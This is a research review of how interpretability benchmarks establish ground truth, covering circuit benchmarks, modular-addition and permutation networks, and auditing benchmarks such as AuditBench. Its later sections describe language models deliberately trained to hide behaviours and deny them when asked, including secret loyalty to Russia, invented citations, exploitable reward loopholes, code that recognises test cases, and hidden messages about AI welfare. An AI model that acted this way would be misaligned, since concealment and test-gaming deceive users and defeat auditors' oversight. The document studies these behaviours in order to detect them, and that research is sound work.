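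They also argue, plausibly, that changing so many components at once puts the network in an unfamiliar state. The first version of SIIT disturbed only one outside component at a time, so it did not prepare these models for the joint test. It also allowed backup behaviour, in which other outside components become active and compensate for the disturbed one. A single-component test can miss this, so the accuracy of the first 16 models in such tests is weaker evidence than it seems. For the 69 later models, the revised training disturbs about half of the outside components at once.

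SIIT also doesn't specify how a component encodes its variable. It matches a variable with an entire attention head or MLP and allows any encoding inside that component, as long as the swaps have the right effect. In the GPT-2-based model, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it correctly identifies how they represent their variables.

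### Can several circuits fit equally well?

Even if the reference circuit is a correct account of the network, it might not be the only account that passes the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this with networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

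They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. Finally, they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate programs and looking for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test. They found 159 matches, including some for each program.

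As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

The first test is fairly easy to pass because XOR has only four input combinations, and a circuit passes if it gives the right answers by itself, whether or not the full network relies on it. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in unnecessary parts, since the search did not require them to be minimal. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they passed the same kind of interchange test that IIT uses. SIIT rules out some alternative explanations by training the components outside the circuit not to affect the output, but it does not rule out other explanations of what happens inside the circuit.

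Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They also accept that large language models could be different, but think this would need to be shown. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) question whether different circuits always mean different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency group generally worked for the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by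 most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They conclude that the search algorithm had picked different versions of the same computation. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed that their tests could distinguish the two mechanisms. However, they did not look for differences at the level of single token positions or features inside a component. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for another set of circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. The reply therefore works for some cases of multiple circuits but not all.

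Yavuz found that even within a small group of neurons, separate subsets can have the same effect. In two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, he replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from a question about the first step alone. Three language models then often gave the answer to the first step (Simba instead of Scar). He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. He identified these pairs from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check them by generating text.

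A benchmark that scores circuits by their overlap with a single reference circuit is too strict if another circuit describes the same computation equally well.

### Which connections belong to the reference circuit?

Gupta and colleagues used the first 16 models to compare circuit-discovery methods, grading each by how well it distinguished the connections in the reference circuit from all others. ACDC and EAP-IG did best. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output, while EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients averaged over several steps. EAP, a simpler gradient method, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every test. EAP's low score might partly reflect how they made the models.

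The list of connections is also less certain than the list of components, because none of SIIT's loss terms tests individual connections. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, where any later component can use it, even if the program's graph does not connect the two.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, encountered this problem when they tried to run InterpBench's reference circuits one connection at a time. InterpBench runs a circuit by keeping the chosen components and everything they send out, so keeping only the listed connections could remove contributions that the circuit normally had. Geng and colleagues therefore kept every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals at every scored position, whether they replaced the remaining signals with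 values from other inputs, with averages or with zeros. They left out one task whose conversion they could not resolve, then chose the ten largest circuits that passed.

The table shows six of them. Agreement is the share of held-out answers on which the circuit matched the complete model when Geng and colleagues replaced all signals outside the circuit with values from other inputs. The last column gives the average agreement of EAP-IG's circuits, which have the same number of connections as the reference.

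| Task | Listed connections | Connections after conversion | Agreement of the reference | Agreement of EAP-IG's circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 113 (the largest) | 30 | 587 | 99.93% | 100% |
| Reverse the sequence | 14 | 177 | 97.78% | 100% |
| Divide by the largest element | 20 | 127 | 100% | 100% |
| Return the last element | 14 | 112 | 97.33% | 99.79% |
| Swap neighbouring numbers | 13 | 111 | 99.41% | 100% |
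| Normalise token frequencies | 10 | 72 | 99.33% | 99.97% |

Across the ten tasks, the references agreed with the models on 97.33% to 100% of answers. The test changed everything except the listed components at once, so this is good evidence that those components account for nearly all of the models' behavior. All ten models belong to the later 69, so the result does not remove the doubts about the first 16.

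The correct list of connections probably lies somewhere between the two counts. The short list can omit connections the model needs, while the long one includes every outgoing connection, needed or not. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components in their Pythia circuits raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. If the true list for task 113 had 100 connections, a method that found all of them would appear to have at least 70 false positives when scored against the short list, and at least 487 misses when scored against the long one.

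The last column of the table shows that on nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's answers slightly better on average than the reference circuit did. EAP-IG's circuits may include connections that the reference wrongly leaves out, or they may just be better at producing the right answers when the rest of the network receives unusual signals. A score based on overlap with the reference would penalise them in either case.

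### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

If the reference circuit is uncertain, one could grade circuits by faithfulness instead. The usual procedure keeps the circuit, replaces all other signals and measures how closely the output matches that of the complete model. Geng and colleagues defined the score as

F = −(average KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit),

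so higher values are better. They tested whether F chooses the right circuit from a pair of equal size. The better circuit, by their definition, is the one that agrees with the model's answers more often on 100 new inputs, with signals from other inputs replacing everything outside the circuit. They call it a misranking if F is higher for the other one.

To make the comparison independent of any discovery method, they swapped some of the reference circuits' connections for others, from a single connection up to 75% of them, usually with 30 versions at each level. The table gives their total counts across the ten InterpBench tasks. The rows show what replaced the missing signals when they calculated F.

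| Replacement | Misranked pairs of edited circuits | Misranked pairs of a reference and an edited circuit | Misrankings in the previous column that cost at least 5 points of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0 of 50 |
| Averages | 6.0% | 4.7% | 1 of 84 |
| Zeros | 33.2% | 30.5% | 364 of 539 |

The score almost always ranked the reference correctly when it used values from other inputs, and its mistakes were minor, but it could fail badly when it used zeros. On one task, which swaps certain neighbouring elements, it got 71.7% of the comparisons with the reference wrong. The reference matched the model's answers 99.89% of the time, while the circuits wrongly ranked above it matched them 61 percentage points less often on average.

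A score that ranks the reference correctly can still be unreliable for comparing the alternatives. On the task of dividing by the largest element, F never ranked an edited circuit above the reference, but it misranked 4.5% of the pairs of edited circuits, even with values from other inputs. The circuits in these misranked pairs differed in agreement by an average of 11.6 points.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that discovery methods had produced, including circuits for four tasks in ordinarily trained language models. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits found by the same method when values from other inputs were used as replacements, and the average loss of agreement in those cases.

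| Method | InterpBench: misranked | InterpBench: average loss | Ordinary language models: misranked | Ordinary language models: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% | 0.32 points | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 0.11 points | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 0.34 points | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 16.2% | 0.12 points | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The misranking rates for ordinary models are high, but most of the losses are small, so a different set of 100 test inputs might reverse some of the comparisons. The evidence against using zeros is stronger, because with zeros the score often ranked clearly worse circuits higher. Two other formulas for faithfulness, both based on the gap between right and wrong answers, had similar misranking rates with values from other inputs.

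Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes how the components behave. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which the error also appeared on new inputs and the loss was at least half a point. They restored some of the original signals outside the two circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both the validation inputs and the new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

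This shows that the replaced signals contributed to the errors, although the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

The study's main limitation is that it tests behaviour and not the mechanism directly. A circuit can give the same answers as the model without being the part of the model that produces them, as the XOR networks showed. The test of which circuit is better also replaces signals with values from other inputs, so it may favour circuits that tolerate this replacement. A misranking therefore shows that two measures of a circuit's behaviour disagree, but not which of the two circuits the model uses.

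## Can the logic of a task or earlier human analysis supply the ground truth?

A compiled transformer's ground truth comes from a program written into its weights. Some benchmarks have no such program, and their designers instead assume that a network trained on a well-understood task must use the task's obvious variables, or that a published analysis of a model is correct. Both assumptions can fail, even for very small networks.

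### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do this much as a person reads a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then reported that similar networks trained on the same data could use a different method, called the pizza.

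Both methods place the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, n is at an angle of 30n degrees. The clock method adds the two angles. For 10 and 3, this gives 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores an angle A as the pair (cos A, sin A), so it has to add angles using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

This means multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do.

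The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles its direction. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, so the answer is at 30°, which is 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. A network can approximate the doubling without multiplying its inputs, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values.

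The two methods give a candidate answer at angle C these scores:

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Direction of the midpoint | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 1 | 0.97 |
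| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 1 | 0 |

When the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so the pizza method can't determine the answer from it. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one pizza network, which added numbers modulo 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4%.

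A benchmark designer might assume that the network must compute the position of the sum on the circle and then read off the answer. That is right for the clock, but in a pizza network the midpoints for 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 are on opposite sides of the centre, even though the sums are the same. The benchmark would therefore give a lower score to a method that correctly reported the midpoint.

Zhong and colleagues found that the choice between the methods depended on the architecture. They mixed a transformer's learned attention with constant attention, which treats all positions alike:

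attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention.

Networks with a high α tended to learn the clock, while those with a low α tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than attention. Both kinds reached 100% validation accuracy, so measuring accuracy would not have distinguished them.

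Many networks matched neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not decode. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used imperfect circles.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the division into clocks and pizzas in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and examined the values entering a group of its neurons. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the values formed a filled disc, as expected if the network adds the two points. They found the same pattern across hundreds of their own networks, with either learned or constant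 attention, and concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence that the two types of network start in much the same way. But the analysis of the larger set assumes that each neuron adds one wave for each input, and it concerns the values entering the first layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues also found differences in the networks' outputs. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in their pizza network, but much less in their clock network. The networks might therefore share an early step but differ in later ones.

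*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that fits both. Each neuron responds to answers that are close together on one circle. One circle leaves several candidates, so the network combines several circles to identify the right answer. The number of circles it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

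An answer key written at this level could be right for both clocks and pizzas, but it would be too general to grade a claim about what a particular layer computes. A more specific key would have to change with the architecture. For example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when a network receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the disc becomes a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that takes four dimensions to describe here.

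### How do networks multiply permutations?

A similar dispute concerns permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Carrying out one permutation and then another gives a third, called their product. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone. Two teams trained the same kind of one-hidden-layer network to predict the product of any two of these permutations, and reached different conclusions about how the network did so.

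Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways to represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab.

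Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case in which the matrices are single numbers, +1 or −1. They concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first permutation moves the object in position 1 to position j, and the second moves the object in position k to position 5. The product moves the object from 1 to 5 only if j = k. One neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

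| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when j and k match. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and knowing which of these moves occur is enough to identify the product.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish by the network's outputs. For one common representation with 4 × 4 matrices, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same position, minus one. A network that counted matching positions would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues make this point more generally and argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well.

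They also tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' usual activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, with the absolute value improved the networks' predictions. This would be expected if the neurons only need to distinguish zero from other values.

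In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and this rearrangement produces the cosets. For five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

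Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of a network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of permutations measures accuracy exactly, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. For all 100 networks they trained, the coset account guaranteed only 0%. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every pair, but gave no useful guarantee for roughly half. They found that many of the networks in that half did not fit their account.

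A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn the account into a proof and may have been too pessimistic. A more serious problem is that when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network the account could not fit, the results still supported it. The interventions could have ruled the account out, but their results did not show that it was right.

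The disagreement is still only partly resolved. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads each neuron to specialise in a single basic matrix representation. The proof covers two-layer networks with a squaring activation function, trained on the complete multiplication table. It supports Chughtai and colleagues' observation about neurons, but Stander and colleagues had seen the same specialisation and explained it using cosets. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still starts from the matrix-multiplication account.

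In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute to argue for common auditing standards, since both original papers had passed peer review. In 2023, a benchmark designer could have used either paper as the answer key and marked the other team's findings wrong.

### Board games and the designer's list of features

Researchers have also used the obvious variables of board games to grade sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary language model, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, used models trained on records of chess and Othello games. They listed facts about the board, such as "there is a knight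 on f3", and checked whether the autoencoder had a feature for each one. To calculate a coverage score, they took the best F1 score that any feature achieved for each fact and averaged these scores.

The list is the designer's guess about how the model represents the board, and earlier work on Othello shows how such a guess can be wrong. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves and tried to read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's internal values. Linear classifiers did poorly at this, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that they did very well when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

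Suppose a benchmark lists "black disc on d3", but the network has a feature for "current player's disc on d3". If each colour is equally common on that square, whoever's turn it is, half of the positions that activate the feature have a black disc there. The feature is also active in half of the positions with a black disc. Its precision, recall and F1 score are therefore all 0.5, even though it describes the network perfectly.

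A designer who knows this can correct the list, but only because someone has already worked out which variables the network uses. Both Othello teams also changed the network's predicted moves by editing its internal representation of the board, which is better evidence that the network uses the board than a classifier's accuracy. The list may still omit other features, such as one for a pattern of several pieces, and coverage would not count them if an autoencoder found them.

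### Published circuits as answer keys

A benchmark designer can use what researchers have already found in a model instead of guessing the variables. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. A typical prompt mentions that Mary and John visited a shop, then names John again as the person handing over a drink, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The model should predict "Mary". In the published account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to direct the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the end. InterpBench includes a simplified version of this circuit.

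*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce this analysis and five others. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could inspect attention patterns, see which words a component's output favoured, and replace a component's output with its value on another input. It then grouped components with similar roles. A second model, GPT-5, matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

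The agent did fairly well but usually did not match the published analyses perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well. Each circuit had only two to seven published roles to choose from, so some matches could have been luck.

Some of the disagreements raised doubts about the answer key. One published analysis describes head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent did not consistently find this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 samples from a large collection of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

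The label may still be right for the original task, since the published analysis concerned sentences about people giving things to each other, and a head may behave differently on other text. But "previous-token head" sounds like a general description, and an agent that more accurately reported a less consistent pattern would lose marks.

Evidence from another circuit is stronger because it comes from the task itself. In prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the", 40 heads in LLaMA-7B supposedly fetch the right object, "apple". Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that only 12 attended most to the correct object at least half the time. One head attended most to the correct object in 17% of cases, and in 66% its output most strongly favoured a wrong object from the prompt.

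In another test, replacing a head's output with its value from a different prompt noticeably raised the probability of the correct object in at most 18% of cases, which means that few of the heads often lowered that probability. The label may therefore be a fair summary of what the heads do together. But the benchmark grades an explanation of each head separately, so the label has to be right for each head.

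### Has the agent seen the answers?

A published answer key can also be in a model's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it named the published name movers and most of the other heads, with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the problem would have been easy to miss. For the box task, Claude did not recall the published circuit but guessed a similar procedure from a single example.

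To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the true experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed at low values of α but fell substantially above 0.7, so the agent was not just reciting the published answer. However, its good performance with moderate noise could mean that it remembered the circuit or that the pattern in the results was still visible. The fall at high noise doesn't rule out memory, since an agent that remembered the answer might still abandon it when the evidence seemed to contradict it. A better test would use an unpublished circuit. Haklay and colleagues published the components and roles for all six tasks, so later models may have seen these answers too.

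### Grading by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They first swap the weights that determine where the two heads look, then separately swap those that determine what the heads write. For each swap, they measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, and the distance between the heads is

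distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they write).

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. If a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, for instance, the score is 0.2. The table shows the average scores for five of the six tasks. Haklay and colleagues report none for the sixth, whose circuit includes MLP layers as well as attention heads.

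| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) | One-pass system's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

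The published groupings beat random ones on every task, so they reflect something real about the models. But none scored above 0.21, and on the acronym task the best grouping from each AI system scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published one. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones. This gives the measure some support, but the comparison relies on the answer keys that the measure is supposed to replace.

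A low score could mean that the published groups are wrong or that swapping is a poor test. Two heads in different layers may do the same job but receive information in different forms, so swapping their weights would disrupt both. Conversely, two heads that barely affect the output would seem interchangeable even if they did unrelated things. Haklay and colleagues present the measure only as a proof of concept.

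It also grades only the grouping, so an agent that put the three name movers together but described them as heads that detect punctuation would receive the same score as one that described them correctly.

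## Do language models trained to hide a behaviour actually have it?

Most models trained to hide a behaviour show it more often than the model they were trained from. They may not show it strongly enough to serve as ground truth, since six of 13 models failed a stricter test in 2026. Even when the behaviour is clearly present, the training can change the model in other ways, and an interpretability tool may detect those changes instead.

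### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers usually fine-tune a model organism in one of three ways. They can train it to imitate chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or train it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and reports, that describe a model with the behaviour. They can also use preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers marked as good and less likely to give answers marked as bad. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use unpaired answers.

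An auditing benchmark gives the trained model to an investigator, usually another language model, which has to identify the hidden behaviour. Researchers measure how much a tool helps by comparing the investigator's results with and without it. The answer key is the description of the behaviour that the designers used to make the training data.

In AuditBench, every model plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from an invented company. Sheshadri and colleagues made the transcripts by instructing a version of Claude to act as PRISM-4 with the chosen behaviour. Other models generated 3,000 situations, some borderline, and held short conversations with it. For the documents, one model wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4, and another expanded this account into 40,000 texts.

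Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made them too easy to audit. The designers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and trained the other half with KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, there are 56 models.

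The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, submits ten guesses about each model, and another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue.

### What the designers of AuditBench checked

Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios meant to bring out each behaviour and had a language model score the responses on a ten-point scale, counting a score of 5 or more as a sign of the behaviour. All 56 models they built from Llama 3.3 70B showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They report that the models they built from the smaller Qwen3-14B also display the hidden behaviours.

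This is good evidence that the training had an effect, but the check compares each model with the original and sets no minimum rate. The scenarios also came from the same procedure that produced the training transcripts. Even the models trained on documents were also trained on 1,000 of those transcripts, which the designers included in the training against confession. The check therefore shows that the behaviour appears in situations like the training examples, when a system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4. An investigator who asks other questions may see much less of it.

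The designers also looked for behaviours they had not planted. In about a fifth of 11,060 investigation transcripts, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply. All but five of these 2,240 transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The designers traced the fault to a bug in the KTO training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

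Before the correction, an investigator that reported this fault would have described the model accurately but received no credit. Investigators also get no credit for accurately reporting oddities that a model inherits from Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these oddities complicate the scoring.

### A stricter test of 13 models

Kane, Jiao and colleagues needed models that definitely had a hidden behaviour, because they were testing a new way to detect one. Their method trains a small random part of a model on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will pick it up faster. Before using any AuditBench models, they preregistered two criteria, which they report in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*:

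- The model must show its behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of the original Qwen3-14B must be above 20 percentage points.

They screened models for 13 of the 14 behaviours, leaving out the one in which the model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. All 13 models were versions of Qwen3-14B, trained on transcripts and then with KTO. The trigger prompts were ordinary requests. For the model that withholds help when animals might suffer, one trigger prompt was a question about how to set snap traps for rats in a garage, and its matching control was about how to fix a water leak there. For the model that gives only praise to researchers at Anthropic, the two prompts described the same flawed experiment but named different employers.

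Seven models passed, including the two just described. Of the other five, one expresses scepticism about AI laws, one invents citations on AI safety, one encourages emotional attachment, one defends the dignity of objects, and one writes code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

Six of the models failed. One was supposed to encode messages about AI welfare as numbers and hide them in text it believed to be synthetic training data. The table shows the other five, with the instructions Kane and colleagues gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

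| Behaviour | AuditBench's description | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way" | Unwarranted praise of weak work, with no real criticism |
| Deference | Agrees with users even when they are wrong | Affirming the user's error |
| Secret loyalty | Has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests | A conclusion that clearly favours Russian state positions |
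| Self-promotion | Has a subtle bias towards promoting itself | Clear self-promotion, or whitewashing of criticism |
| Reward loopholes | Adds exploitable loopholes when it writes reward functions | A clearly exploitable design with no warning |

If the six models lacked their behaviours, a perfect detector tested on all 13 would find hidden behaviours in only seven and score 54%. Kane and colleagues avoided this problem by screening the models first, and their method then distinguished all seven from Qwen3-14B.

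### Is the behaviour absent, or is the test unsuitable?

Some models may have the behaviour and still fail the test for it. A model that flatters "in a sensible and appropriate way" might praise an essay warmly and still name its faults. A judge looking for praise without criticism would give that response a low score. Similarly, a subtle preference for Russian interests might show in what a policy analysis emphasises but not in its conclusion.

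The second criterion also depends on how often the original model shows the behaviour. If Qwen3-14B already flatters users or writes careless reward functions, a model organism may do so most of the time and still fail because the difference is too small. The number of prompts also matters. Suppose the model organism shows a behaviour in 60% of responses and the original in 30%. With 200 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about 21 to 39 points, and the model organism passes. With 50 prompts per model, the interval is about 11 to 49 points, and the same model organism fails.

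Deference might appear mainly in longer conversations. The judge graded single responses, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues tried Petri, a tool that holds conversations of up to 15 turns. Their investigator identified deference in 41 of 64 runs on the Llama models when given Petri's summaries, compared with 17 of 64 with ordinary chat. The investigator also reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models through ordinary chat, but both behaviours failed the screen in Qwen. Llama, the larger model, may have learned them better. But an investigator with ten guesses might well include flattery for any chatbot, so a correct guess is weaker evidence of the behaviour than a measured rate.

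The screen shows that the six behaviours were too weak, or too similar to the original model's behaviour, to be detected reliably with these prompts. It doesn't prove that they are absent. For a benchmark, a behaviour this hard to detect is almost as serious a problem as a missing one, because an auditor who sees only a few dozen responses may find no sign of it. Running AuditBench's own scenarios with the stricter criteria would help to show whether the behaviours are missing or just hard to detect with these prompts.

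The result also covers only one base model and one of the four training combinations, so it is not an estimate of how many of the 56 Llama models would fail. All 13 models had KTO training, so if Kane and colleagues used the earlier versions, some might have had the bug that the designers later corrected.

Other evidence suggests that planting can fail or succeed only partly. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, such as a love of cats, from training data containing only number sequences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, wanted to study such models but found only one publicly available model that reliably showed its preference.

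*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three models trained to serve, respectively, a grader, OpenAI's leadership and the user. The user model said that it optimised for the leadership on 7% of questions and for the grader on 5%. The other two models strayed from their targets on at most 2%. When earlier versions of the user model failed to side with the user, they sometimes reasoned about an instruction hierarchy that put the system's instructions above the user's. The new training data contained no such reasoning, so the model had learned it earlier, and it competed with the planted goal.

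All these checks test what a model does. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that AuditBench's designers verified only that the behaviour was strong enough, which leaves open whether the models believe what they learned to hide.

### Decision trees in Pando

Pando's planted behaviour is an exact rule, which leaves less room for disputes about judges and prompts. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 100,000 cases for each rule. A case might describe a car by its colour, horsepower and eight other fields, and the model must decide whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree that determines the correct answer from one to four of the fields. The researchers phrased the training cases in about 1,000 ways and tested the models in a format that did not occur in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising the wording.

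A third of the models were trained to follow each answer with the true reason, a third to give only the answer, and a third to give a false reason based on fields the tree never uses. There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and these three types of training.

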